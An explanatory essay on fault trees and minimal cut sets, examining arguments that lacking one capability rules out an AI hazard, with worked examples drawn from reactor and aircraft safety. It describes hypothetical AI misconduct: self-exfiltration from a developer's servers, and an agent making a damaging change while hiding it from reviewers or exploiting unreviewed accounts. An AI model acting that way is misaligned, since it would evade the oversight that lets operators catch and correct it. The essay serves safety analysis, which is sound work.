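# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and the claim that one missing capability rules out an AI hazard

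## What a fault tree is and why it is applied to AI capabilities

Some arguments for the safety of an AI system start from the premise that a harm requires three capabilities, A, B and C. A capability here is something the system can do when a person or another program sets it to the task. If tests show that the system lacks B, the conclusion is that it cannot cause the harm, however good it is at A and C. In a weaker version, B is rare, so the harm is at least as rare. Both versions are single-capability bounds, because they use the absence or rarity of one required capability to rule out the harm or cap its probability.

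The logic comes from safety engineering, where analysts draw it as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back through AND and OR gates to the events that could combine to cause it. Engineers have used fault trees on missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors since the early 1960s and have learned where they go wrong.

### Events and gates

Take a house with a damp basement and an electric pump that keeps it dry. The unwanted outcome, a flooded basement, is the top event and stands at the head of the tree. Two things must happen together to produce it: heavy rain falls, and the pump does not run. An AND gate joins them, because an AND gate passes only if all its inputs occur. The pump, in turn, stops if its motor burns out or if the power goes off. Either is enough, so these two sit under an OR gate, which passes if at least one of its inputs occurs. On one line, the tree reads:

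basement floods = heavy rain AND (motor burns out OR power goes off)

Rain, the burnt-out motor and the power cut are the basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. The analyst chooses where to stop. For example, an electrician could trace the motor's failure to its bearings or windings. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) call the stopping point the limit of resolution, and advise analysts who want to calculate a probability to stop at components for which failure data exist.

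Two combinations of events flood this basement: rain with a burnt-out motor, and rain with a power cut. Each is a minimal cut set, a set of basic events that together cause the top event and no longer do so if any one is removed. Finding these sets in larger trees takes some algebra. Rain belongs to both sets, which makes it a necessary event. If the same house were in a desert where heavy rain never falls, then according to this tree the basement wouldn't flood even if the pump failed. The single-capability bound treats B as a necessary event, like rain in this example.

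*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) also uses the tree to identify which events an engineer would have to prevent. A path set is a set of basic events whose joint absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. The handbook gives minimal path sets the more descriptive name "minimal prevention sets". The basement has two minimal path sets. One contains only the rain, and the other contains the motor failure and the power cut. The claim that a single missing capability makes an AI system safe means that this capability forms a path set by itself.

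Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet for people who design and manage aircraft systems, gives a rule for choosing between gates. If an event will cause the next higher event by itself, it goes under an OR gate. If it will not, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause the higher event and uses an AND gate. For instance, a failed antiskid unit, a slippery runway and a severe crosswind could together send a landing aircraft off the runway.

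To prevent the outcome of an AND gate, a defender has to block only one input and can pick whichever is easiest, but an OR gate requires blocking every input, because any one of them is enough to cause the hazard. Vesely and colleagues illustrate the difference with two amplifiers, each of which fails with a probability of one in a thousand. If the system goes down only when both fail, and they fail independently, the probability of system failure is one in a million. If either failure were enough, it would be about two in a thousand, or roughly two thousand times higher.

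The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the inputs are independent. The single-capability bound holds however the other inputs are related, because the output of an AND gate cannot occur if any one of its inputs cannot occur. But ruling out a single input can require preventing more than one event beneath it. For example, preventing "the pump does not run" requires preventing two events.

### From missile silos to reactors

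According to Butler and Martensen (1989), in *The Fault-Tree Compiler (FTC)*, H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in 1961 and 1962 under an Air Force contract on the launch control system of the Minuteman, an intercontinental ballistic missile. Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, names both Watson and a colleague, A. Mearns. The concern was a launch that nobody had ordered, which could not be studied safely by trial and error.

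Boeing, one of the Minuteman contractors, took the idea further in a 1963 working document, the *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*. The plan credits the Bell study of September 1962 with introducing fault trees and sets out to determine the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches. Its sample tree defines an inadvertent launch as, at minimum, the silo cover coming off and the first stage igniting. The tree has three branches: the final launch sequence starts improperly from the beginning, it starts partway through after random failures have completed the skipped steps, or random failures produce the launch events without any sequence. Vesely and colleagues report that analysts ultimately drew only three trees for the Minuteman and found that these covered the whole system.

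By Ericson's timeline, Boeing began using fault trees on commercial aircraft around 1966, and the nuclear industry adopted them in the 1970s. The most famous nuclear application began in 1972, when the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the work and published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study explains that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured" because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants of the relevant kind then operating had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how fierce criticism of the numbers led the NRC to partly reject the study in 1979, though its method is now standard.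 The NRC published its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981, based on a course that more than 200 staff and contractors had taken. One of its four authors, David Haasl, had recognized the technique's value at Boeing in 1963.

The summary of the 1975 study also contains an argument that one missing condition rules out a hazard. The NRC explains that a nuclear power plant cannot explode like an atomic bomb because only 3 to 5 percent of the uranium in its fuel is uranium-235, the type that weapons require. Since this necessary condition is missing, nobody has to examine the others. The argument is good because physics shows that there is no way around the missing ingredient, and the composition of the fuel is easy to check. But it rules out only a nuclear explosion. The same fuel can melt and release radioactivity, which is a different top event and the one Rasmussen's team spent three years studying.

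### Backward from an outcome, forward from a trigger

The reactor study also used event trees, which are easy to confuse with fault trees. An event tree begins with a trigger, such as a pipe break that causes a reactor to lose its cooling water, and works forward. It branches on whether the emergency cooling works and, if it doesn't, on how long the containment building holds. The branches end in different outcomes, from repairs to a release of radioactivity. A fault tree begins with one of those outcomes and works back to everything that could have led to it. Vesely and colleagues compare the fault tree analyst to Sherlock Holmes, who starts with the crime and must reconstruct the events behind it.

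Large risk assessments combine fault trees and event trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe each sequence in such an assessment as an AND gate whose inputs are the trigger and the events that follow it. Fault trees give the probability that a given safety system fails when it is needed in the sequence.

To argue that a missing capability rules out a hazard, an analyst has to work backward from the harm to find what all routes to it have in common. Someone who starts from a trigger, such as a model gaining access to the internet, can follow a hundred branches to harmless endings without learning whether another trigger leads to the harm. Work on AI risk has begun to use this backward approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for tracing pathways forward from a system's characteristics and backward from the harm to society,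 and for examining how a capability can act as a bottleneck.

### What changes when the events are capabilities

In a fault tree for AI, some of the basic events that the defender wants to prevent are successes rather than breakdowns such as a pump failure. A capable AI system may cause harm by doing something very well, such as finding a security hole or writing a working protocol.

Analysts identify such events through a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. Jackson and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which people use an AI system for a cyber or biological attack, from loss of control, in which the danger comes from the system itself. In a simple loss-of-control threat model, an AI model copies itself out of its developer's servers and keeps running somewhere else. It would have to get past the developer's security, obtain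 money or computers, and avoid notice for long enough to matter. This is a combined hazard, a danger that requires several AI capabilities together.

An inability argument is a structured argument that an AI system is safe because it cannot do what the harm requires. The term comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four families: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability arguments first and move to the others as systems become more powerful.

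Their standard requires the inability to hold in any realistic setting, including one in which the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team (specialists who play the attacker) first lists the strategies that users or the system itself might pursue. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails a task could not carry out the corresponding strategy. Finally, the developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on them.

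In this procedure, different weaknesses can block different strategies. A system might lack one skill that the first strategy needs and another that the second needs, just as a homeowner might guard against both motor failure and power cuts. The single-capability bound is the special case in which the same weakness blocks every strategy.

Fault trees are attractive mainly because nobody can safely test the combined hazard. A trial realistic enough to settle whether a model can escape and survive on its own would involve letting it escape. A full test of whether a model can help amateurs produce a dangerous pathogen would, if it succeeded, produce one. Missile engineers and reactor analysts faced the same problem, and they also reasoned about the whole from the parts they could study. A single capability is far easier to test. For example, evaluators can put a model in a sealed environment,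 plant a flaw in some software, and see whether the model finds it. They can then repeat the test on the next model and compare the results.

Another reason is that testing every combination of capabilities soon becomes infeasible. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and Vesely and colleagues, writing about component failures, call even listing all the combinations a "truly Herculean task". If every hazardous combination needed the same capability, testing for that one would spare evaluators nearly all of this work. It could also spare them the harder question of what the system would choose to do if it could, since a system that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its motives.

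### The four premises

If every route to a harm requires capability B, and the system lacks B, then the system cannot cause the harm. This inference is valid, so a critic who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. The argument has four premises when applied to a real AI system.

1. The outcome is well defined, so that people who disagree about the risk could still agree on whether the event had happened. Boeing's silo cover and ignited first stage meet this standard. "Catastrophe" does not, and Clymer and colleagues ask developers to break it down into specific outcomes, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the server. Precision has a cost, though. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event can be too specific as well as too general, and a very exact definition may leave neighbouring harms outside the tree.

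2. The tree is complete, which means that it lists every way the top event can come about. The basement tree is not complete. A burst water pipe can flood the room in the driest summer, and with that route added, rain is no longer a necessary event. Real trees have the same weakness by design, because they include only the faults that the analyst finds credible. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. Jackson and colleagues go further and doubt that analysts can specify the failures of general-purpose AI in advance, as they can for a reactor.

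3. The capability is in every minimal cut set. It is not enough for B to appear in the likeliest route, or in the one that experts discuss most. If B belongs to nine minimal cut sets out of ten, a system without B can still cause the harm by the tenth.

4. The deployed system lacks the capability. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a fault tree treats outcomes as binary, whereas skill comes in degrees, so "lacks" needs a threshold that somebody has to choose and defend. The subject of the premise matters as well. Evaluators often test a model, but what reaches the public is a model together with its tools, the software around it and the people who use it, and Clymer and colleagues require the inability to last for as long as the system is in use, through whatever it learns and however its developers or users modify it.

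## How minimal cut sets are derived

Checking the third premise, that the capability is in every minimal cut set, requires a list of those sets. For the flooded basement, a glance at the tree is enough to produce the list. Listing them is harder when one event appears in several branches, as a capability easily can in an AI threat model, because some of the combinations are then shorter ones with extra events added. A little algebra removes these longer combinations.

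### Boolean rules and exact definitions

In Boolean algebra, which deals with statements that are either true or false, a dot stands for AND and a plus sign for OR. The basement floods if rain · (motor + power) is true. Vesely and colleagues list a full page of rules for such expressions. For a tree made only of AND and OR gates, three of these rules are enough, along with the fact that order and grouping don't matter when terms are all joined by dots or all joined by plus signs.

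- Distribution: X·(Y + Z) = X·Y + X·Z. This multiplies out brackets, as in school algebra. It turns the basement expression into rain·motor + rain·power, which are the two minimal cut sets.
- Idempotence: X·X = X. If a combination contains the same event twice, the event still has to occur only once.
- Absorption: X + X·Y = X. If X is enough by itself, then "X together with Y" is not a further way for the outcome to happen.

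A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (Rauzy, 2018) gives a strict test: a set is a cut set if the top event occurs when every event in the set occurs and no other basic event does. A cut set is minimal if no smaller set inside it passes the same test. In the basement tree, rain, a burnt-out motor and a power cut form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because rain and either of the other two events are enough to cause the top event.

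The condition that no other event occurs matters only in trees with NOT gates, where an extra event might prevent the outcome. A tree built only from AND and OR gates is coherent, meaning that an additional basic event can never prevent the top event. Rauzy points out that the minimal cut sets of a coherent tree are together logically equivalent to the tree, so an analyst can replace the diagram with the list without losing any of the logic. The list is also unique, so two analysts who draw the same logic differently will get the same minimal cut sets.

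### An agent that nobody stops

Take a company that lets an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, work on its computers. The top event T is that the agent makes a damaging change to a live system and nobody stops it. There are five basic events:

- W: the agent has write access to the live system.
- L: it can carry out a long plan.
- K: it knows how people review its work.
- H: it can hide the change from a reviewer who looks.
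- R: reviewers skip accounts like the one it uses.

L, K and H describe the agent, while W and R describe how the company has set things up. The top gate is an AND gate with two inputs. D, the damage, requires W and L. N, the failure of anybody to stop it, sits over an OR gate, because the analyst has thought of three ways it could happen. The agent could know the review process and hide the change (K·H). It could simply have a write-access account that reviewers skip (R·W). Or it could know that reviewers skip such accounts and exploit the fact on purpose (K·R·W). On one line:

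T = (W·L)·(K·H + R·W + K·R·W)

The deliberate version is perhaps the most alarming of the three, and an analyst might well want to give it a separate branch on the diagram.

The standard way to break this down from the top is MOCUS, short for "method for obtaining cut sets", which Fussell and Vesely published in 1972. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, describes it as a table that starts with a single cell, the top event, and grows as the analyst replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row. Each input of an OR gate gets its own copy of the row. AND gates therefore make rows longer, and OR gates make more of them. Calling the three branches under N by the names N1, N2 and N3, the table develops like this:

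| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the top event | T | | |
| Replace T (AND) | D, N | | |
| Replace D (AND) | W, L, N | | |
| Replace N (OR) | W, L, N1 | W, L, N2 | W, L, N3 |
| Replace N1, N2, N3 (AND) | W, L, K, H | W, L, R, W | W, L, K, R, W |
| Delete repeated events | W, L, K, H | W, L, R | W, L, K, R |
| Delete rows that contain a shorter row | W, L, K, H | W, L, R | |

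The same steps in algebra, with the rule that justifies each line:

T = W·L·K·H + W·L·R·W + W·L·K·R·W (distribution)

T = W·L·K·H + W·L·R + W·L·K·R (X·X = X)

T = W·L·K·H + W·L·R (X + X·Y = X, with W·L·R as X and K as Y)

The minimal cut sets are {W, L, K, H} and {W, L, R}. Removing any event from either set leaves a combination that no longer causes T. The deliberate branch drops out because, if reviewers skip the account, the change goes through whether or not the agent knows about it, so K is unnecessary in that row. An agent that knows may be more worrying for other reasons, but its knowledge does not add another way to cause T. W and L are in both sets, while K is only in the first.

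The last two steps were needed only because W, K and R appear more than once in the tree. In Jahanian's example, a safety system with sensors, a relay and two valves, every basic event appears once, so his table ends with seven rows that need no filtering.

### Working from the bottom

Bottom-up substitution uses the same rules in the opposite direction. The analyst begins with the gates that have only basic events beneath them and carries finished expressions upward. In the example, N comes first:

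N = K·H + R·W + K·R·W = K·H + R·W

Absorption removes the redundant branch before it is combined with W and L. Then D = W·L, and multiplying D by N gives W·L·K·H + W·L·R·W, which reduces to the same two minimal cut sets.

Vesely and colleagues warn that working from the bottom up can be more laborious than working from the top down. However, it also gives the analyst the minimal cut sets of every gate. In this example, review can fail in two ways, {K, H} and {R, W}, which the person in charge of reviewing would want to know.

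At an AND gate, the analyst has to combine two lists of cut sets. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, merges every set in one list with every set in the other, deletes repeated events, and removes any set that is not minimal. His example combines three cut sets for the start of an accident with three for the failure of a safety barrier, which gives nine combinations. Because one event appears in both lists, only seven sets remain after these steps.

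### From cut sets to a probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that W has a probability of 0.5, L 0.2, K 0.5, H 0.1 and R 0.05, and that the events are independent, which real capabilities often are not. Calculating upward through the original tree, one gate at a time, gives a probability for T that is about an eighth too low, because W occurs in D and again in two branches of N. D comes to 0.1. The branches under N come to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, and combining them as if they were independent gives 0.0853 for N and 0.0085 for T. An agent that has write access for D also has it for N, but this calculation multiplies by the probability of W both times.

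The cut sets avoid this mistake because each event appears in a set only once:

P(W, L, K, H) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005

P(W, L, R) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005

Adding them gives 0.010. This is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which both sets occur. Both occur when all five events do, which has a probability of 0.00025. Subtracting that gives the exact value, 0.00975.

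The correction is easy with two cut sets. With three, the analyst must subtract the overlap of each pair and then add back the overlap of all three. In general, n cut sets produce 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so twenty produce more than a million. Engineers therefore usually skip the correction and add up the probabilities of the cut sets, which is called the rare-event approximation. This sum never understates the probability if the list of cut sets is complete and the tree is coherent, and safety engineers prefer to err on the high side.

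The overstatement can be large when events are not rare or when many sets overlap. *Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy, 2010) gives the example of a system that fails if any three of its six components fail, each with a probability of 0.1. There are 20 minimal cut sets with a probability of 0.001 each, so the approximation gives 0.02, while the exact value is 0.01585. The next step in the series, subtracting the overlaps of pairs, gives 0.01009, which is too low.

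They consider the approximation safe only for basic events with a probability of up to roughly 0.01. Every number in the agent example exceeds that limit, and the approximation is off by less than 3 percent only because there are just two cut sets and both are improbable. Suppose instead that the agent is more capable and the company more careless, so that W and L are certain, K and H have a probability of 0.9 each, and R has a probability of 0.5. The cut set probabilities then add up to 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact value is 0.905. Reactor components usually have failure probabilities low enough for the approximation, but a skill that evaluators can demonstrate in a model nine times out of ten is far too probable for it.

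A common alternative, the minimal cut set upper bound, calculates the chance that at least one cut set occurs as if the sets were independent, so it never exceeds 1. For the original numbers it gives 1 − 0.995², or 0.009975, which is still a little high because the sets share W and L. Jahanian shows how to improve the bound with little extra calculation by factoring out the events that all the cut sets share. In the example, this means multiplying the 0.1 chance that W and L both occur by the chance that {K, H} or {R} occurs, which is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The result, 0.00975, is exact because {K, H} and {R} have no event in common.

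### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram gives the exact probability without any of these corrections. The analyst takes the events in a fixed order and splits the problem in two at each one, according to whether the event occurs. For the agent, in the order W, L, R, K, H:

1. If W does not occur, T cannot. If it does, go on to L.
2. If L does not occur, T cannot. If it does, go on to R.
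3. If R occurs, T occurs. If it does not, go on to K.
4. If K does not occur, T cannot. If it does, go on to H.
5. T occurs if H does.

Only two paths through the diagram end in T. One is W, L, R, with a probability of 0.005. The other is W, L, not R, K, H, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00475. R occurs in the first path but not in the second, so no situation can follow both, and the probability of T is 0.005 + 0.00475 = 0.00975.

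The "not R" is the main difference from a list of cut sets. Each path of the diagram also records which events along it did not occur, whereas a cut set does not specify the state of events outside it, so two cut sets can overlap. Sinnamon (1996), in *Binary Decision Diagrams for Fault Tree Analysis*, programmed the method, applied it to benchmark trees, and derived both the minimal cut sets and exact probabilities from the diagrams.

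The diagrams can also be compact. Steve Epstein, a risk consultant, told an advisory subcommittee in October 2007 about one with 37,000 nodes that encodes a billion cut sets, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007). But a diagram's size depends heavily on the order in which the analyst takes the events, and the diagram for a large tree may not fit into a computer's memory. Rauzy explains that no program is likely to avoid this problem for all trees, because calculating the probability of a fault tree belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists strongly believe to be hard.

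### Why analysts discard most of the list

Lists of cut sets have the same problem. An AND gate over six OR gates with ten inputs each produces a million rows by itself. Programs for large trees therefore truncate the list by discarding any combination whose probability falls below a cutoff the analyst chooses. SAPHIRE, the program Idaho National Laboratory develops for the NRC, can discard combinations by their probability or by the number of events in them (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2006, *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference*). It does so early in the calculation, before the list becomes unmanageable.

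For a machine made of reliable parts this is reasonable, because a failure that requires many independent breakdowns is extremely unlikely. Rauzy tested how much depends on the cutoff with three models from American and European nuclear plants. He lowered the cutoff in steps of ten until the total probability hardly changed:

| Model | Basic events | Minimal cut sets at the lowest cutoff | Share of the total found with a cutoff of one in 100 million | Basic events in no retained cut set, even at the lowest cutoff |
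|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,733 | 17.6 million | 94% | 13% |
| 2 | 2,312 | 11.5 million | 37% | 17% |
| 3 | 2,816 | 6.1 million | 51% | 23% |

Truncation at a cutoff of one in 100 million removes more than half of the second model's risk. The same cutoff could seem harmless to someone who saw only the first model, where three of the millions of cut sets account for almost three quarters of the probability.

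Truncation makes the estimate too low, so a system can look safer than it is. Epstein and Rauzy calculate that if an analyst keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each and drops a million sets that are each a hundred times less likely, the result understates the risk about tenfold. They add that most practitioners largely ignore the problem. The error has no upper limit, because if an OR gate has enough input events, each with a probability just below the cutoff, the top event can be nearly certain while the program returns zero.

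More detailed modelling can make the estimate worse, which Rauzy calls the model refinement paradox. Suppose the company replaces R with ten separate reasons why reviewers might skip an account, each with a probability of 0.005. The single cut set {W, L, R} becomes ten sets with a probability of 0.0005 each. A cutoff of 0.001 would have kept the original set but removes all ten replacements, so the estimate loses about half of the risk even though the danger is unchanged.

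### The comparison with exact results

Nearly all the tools used the same approximations, so for a long time nobody could say how inaccurate those approximations were on a model of realistic size. In a journal article, *Can we trust PRA?* (2005), Epstein and Rauzy built decision diagrams for a complete nuclear model and compared the results with those from cut sets. The model, from a Japanese plant, covered 181 accident sequences that begin when the plant loses its outside power supply. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, also called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA).

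The cut-set result was below the exact value in 53 sequences and above it in 128. In nine sequences it was too low by more than half. The ranking of the sequences also changed, and plant operators use such rankings to decide what to fix first. Epstein told the subcommittee that the rare-event approximation explains some of the overestimates and truncation some of the underestimates. Another cause of error is that an accident sequence includes both safety systems that fail and safety systems that work. A cut set contains only failures, so the usual programs handle the successes by approximation.

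Epstein and Rauzy caution against drawing definitive conclusions from one model, though they consider it enough to "ring the alarm bell". Members of the subcommittee were less concerned. One asked whether the large errors were in sequences too rare to matter, and Epstein could not remember. The chairman remarked that nobody cares about the difference between 3.2 and 3 in a hundred thousand. When Epstein's group checked one of the NRC's own plant models, the individual sequences again had different values and a different order, but the total probability of core damage was almost identical. Epstein thought this was luck, because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. For the service water system of the Seabrook plant, however, the truncated sum was ten times too low.

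For an AI system, errors in the input probabilities would probably outweigh all of this. Doubling every probability in the agent example raises the answer more than elevenfold, from 0.00975 to 0.112, because the errors multiply within each cut set. When Rauzy doubled the inputs of his three nuclear models, a change well within the uncertainty he considers realistic, their totals rose by factors of 10, 26 and 17. Reactor analysts can narrow the range with failure records for pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable record of how often an AI agent hides a change.

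### When the list matters more than the total

The strict single-capability bound uses only the cut sets, so errors in the probabilities don't affect it, but it is very sensitive to missing cut sets. Suppose the company's reviewers are more diligent and R has a probability of 0.01. The set {W, L, R} then has a probability of 0.001, and a cutoff of 0.002 removes it. The estimated total falls only moderately, from 0.00595 to 0.005. But the only remaining set is {W, L, K, H}, so anyone who reads it will conclude that an agent without K is safe, even though that agent can still do the damage through an account that nobody reviews.

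A limit on the number of events per set can mislead in the same way. If the analyst discards every set with more than three events, {W, L, K, H} is lost and R appears indispensable, although the two sets are equally likely with the original numbers. Such a limit is particularly unsuitable for combined hazards, because their cut sets tend to be long.

An analyst can check a claim about one capability without listing the minimal cut sets. In a coherent tree, the analyst assumes that the capability is absent and every other basic event occurs, then works up through the gates once. If the top event still occurs, at least one cut set does not include the capability. In the example, setting K to false leaves R·W true, so N is true and therefore T is true. A computer can do this in a moment even for a tree with thousands of gates, and the check uses no probabilities or cutoffs.

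## When preventing one event prevents the outcome

L passes the check that K failed. An agent that cannot carry out a long plan cannot do the damage, so the top event T does not occur even if the agent has write access (W), knows the review process (K), can hide its changes (H) and works through an account that reviewers skip (R). L is in both minimal cut sets, {W, L, K, H} and {W, L, R}, while K is only in the first. In any coherent tree, an event passes the check exactly when it belongs to every minimal cut set, and the single-capability bound depends on this fact.

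### The equivalence and its proof

For a basic event x in a coherent tree, these statements are equivalent:

(a) x is in every minimal cut set, which makes it a necessary event.

(b) The top event cannot occur when x is absent.

(c) {x} is a path set.

*From (a) to (b).* Suppose the top event has occurred. The basic events that occurred form a cut set. Removing events from it one at a time, for as long as the rest are still enough to cause the top event, leaves a minimal cut set. By (a), this set contains x. Every event in it occurred, so x occurred. The top event therefore never occurs without x.

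*From (b) to (c).* For a set whose only member is x, (b) is the definition of a path set.

To show that (c) implies (a), suppose some minimal cut set does not contain x. If all the events in that set occur and no others do, the top event occurs without x, which contradicts (c).

Removing events one at a time is safe because the tree is coherent.

*A Modular Approach to Fault Tree Analysis* (Olmes and Wolf, 1979) analyzes a tree with nine basic events and four minimal cut sets: {3, 6, 7}, {4, 5, 6, 7}, {1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 9}. Events 6 and 7 are in all four, so each is a path set by itself, meaning that preventing either one prevents the top event. Event 5 is in three of the four, so if it were prevented, the top event could still occur through {3, 6, 7}.

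An analyst can see some necessary events in the diagram without any algebra. If only AND gates lie between a basic event and the top event, the basic event is necessary, because none of those gates can be true without it. W and L are necessary for this reason in the agent example. An event that appears in every branch under an OR gate can also be necessary, but the analyst needs the list of cut sets or the check to identify it.

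### A cap on the probability

The weaker version of the single-capability bound, in which the capability is rare rather than absent, follows from (b). Every situation in which T occurs is also one in which x occurs, so

P(T) = P(T and x) = P(x) · P(T given x).

The last factor is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Therefore

P(T) ≤ P(x).

The inequality holds however x is related to the other events, even if they are certain to occur or occur exactly when x does.

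Multiplying probabilities, unlike using the inequality, assumes that the events are independent. Suppose a harm requires three conditions, each with a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if every system that meets one condition also meets the other two, it is 0.1, a hundred times higher. The inequality's cap of 0.1 is correct in both cases. Vesely and colleagues warn that independence is the best case for a cut set with two or more events, and that the true probability may be considerably higher than the product. Shared causes, such as a training run that improves several skills at once, raise the probability above the product.

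Because the cap needs no assumptions, it is often loose. In the agent example, P(L) is 0.2, so P(T) cannot exceed 0.2. The exact value under independence was 0.00975, about a twentieth of the cap.

If the company instead uses an agent for which P(L) is only 0.01, P(T) falls to about 0.0005, assuming the events are independent and the other probabilities are unchanged. In the worst case, every agent that can carry out a long plan also has write access through an account that nobody reviews, and P(T) is 0.01. P(T) cannot be higher than that, however the events are related and whatever the other probabilities are. For the careless company with the more capable agent, reducing P(L) from 1 to 0.01 would reduce P(T) from 0.905 to about 0.009, even though everything else that the damage requires is likely.

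P(x) caps P(T) only if both refer to the same agent or group of agents. If 0.01 is the chance that a randomly chosen agent has the capability, it caps the chance that this one agent does the damage. A company with a thousand such agents should expect about ten to have the capability, and all ten might use it.

### Path sets and the single point of failure

An analyst can find every path set, including those with several events, by asking when T does *not* occur. The tree simplifies to

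T = W·L·(K·H + R).

De Morgan's theorem, a rule of Boolean algebra, turns a statement into its negation by negating each event and exchanging AND and OR:

not T = not W + not L + (not K + not H)·(not R)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four minimal path sets: {W}, {L}, {K, R} and {H, R}. The company can withhold write access or use an agent incapable of long plans. If it does neither, reviewers have to check every account, and the agent must either not know how they work or be unable to hide a change from them.

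Making the same exchange on the diagram produces what Vesely and colleagues call the dual tree. Its minimal cut sets are the minimal path sets of the original tree. Olmes and Wolf point out that MOCUS, the top-down method for finding cut sets, can therefore find path sets too.

{H} is not a path set, so preventing H reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. If the agent cannot hide anything, the cut set {W, L, K, H} cannot occur, but {W, L, R} still can, and P(T) falls only from 0.00975 to 0.005. Even with a perfect detector of hidden changes, the company would still have about half of its original risk.

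A path set with several events also limits the probability of T. If T occurs, at least one event in every path set must have occurred, so P(T) cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of the events in any one path set. For {H, R}, that sum is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is a tighter bound than the 0.2 from L. Both bounds hold however the events depend on one another. Two rare events can therefore give a tighter bound than a single necessary event if preventing both blocks every route to T.

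If the events are independent, path sets also give a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. For each minimal path set, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one member occurs, then multiplies these chances together. Olmes and Wolf cite a proof by Esary and Proschan that the true probability is at least this product. For the agent, the four chances are 0.5, 0.2, 0.525 and 0.145, and their product is 0.0076. The exact value, 0.00975, lies between this lower bound and the minimal cut set upper bound of 0.009975.

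The mirror image of a necessary event is a single point of failure, an event that is enough to cause the outcome by itself:

| | Cut sets | Path sets |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing x is enough to prevent the outcome | x is in every minimal cut set | {x} is a path set |
| x is enough to cause the outcome (single point of failure) | {x} is a cut set | x is in every minimal path set |

Vesely and colleagues illustrate the second row with two pumps that send water to a reactor through one valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. The minimal path sets, {valve, pump 1} and {valve, pump 2}, are the two ways to keep the water flowing. Both require a working valve, and adding more pumps would not change that.

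They advise designers to eliminate single points of failure by placing AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible. They give the family car as an example of a system not designed this way, and invite readers to list the single events that will immobilize it.

In the agent example, a single point of failure appears if the company wants an agent that can carry out long plans and has write access. W and L are then certain, and the minimal cut sets shrink to {K, H} and {R}. An unreviewed account is now enough to cause the damage, so both remaining path sets, {K, R} and {H, R}, require reviewers to check every account.

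### When no event is necessary

A fault tree has no necessary event if two of its minimal cut sets share no events. Finding two such routes to the harm may be the quickest way to refute a single-capability bound, because the other routes don't have to be listed.

Many engineered systems fail this test. Olmes and Wolf analyse a protective circuit of the kind found in reactor safety systems, with 29 basic events and 100 minimal cut sets. Eight of those sets contain only one event each, so no event can belong to all 100. Ruling out the circuit's failure requires preventing all eight of those events and at least one event in each of the other 92 sets, which contain two or three events each.

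In general, the defender has to prevent a set of events that includes at least one member of every minimal cut set. Such a set is a path set, and it can be small even when no single event is necessary. In one of Vesely and colleagues' examples, a motor running for too long after a test has seven minimal cut sets. One relay's failure appears in four of them, and another relay's failure appears in the other three. Neither failure is necessary for the overrun, but preventing both prevents it.

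For a nuclear power plant, which has thousands of components and millions of cut sets, engineers do this search with a procedure called Top Event Prevention Analysis. According to Youngblood and Le Blanc (2018), in *Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack*, it dates from the late 1980s. It was meant to select a subset of a facility's equipment that could form the core of the safety case if only that subset received special care. The procedure starts from the list of minimal cut sets. For each one, the analyst writes down all the acceptable ways of preventing it, then combines the results for all the cut sets with AND and simplifies. Each term of the simplified expression is a prevention set, a group of events whose prevention is enough to prevent the top event.

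The analyst decides what counts as acceptable. If blocking one event per cut set is enough, the prevention sets are the minimal path sets. But protection can fail, so Youngblood and Le Blanc prefer to block at least two events in every cut set, which they call Level 2 prevention. In an example with 96 cut sets of three events each, they find a prevention set of 14 events. Even if every event outside this set occurs, at least two events in the set must also occur before the system fails.

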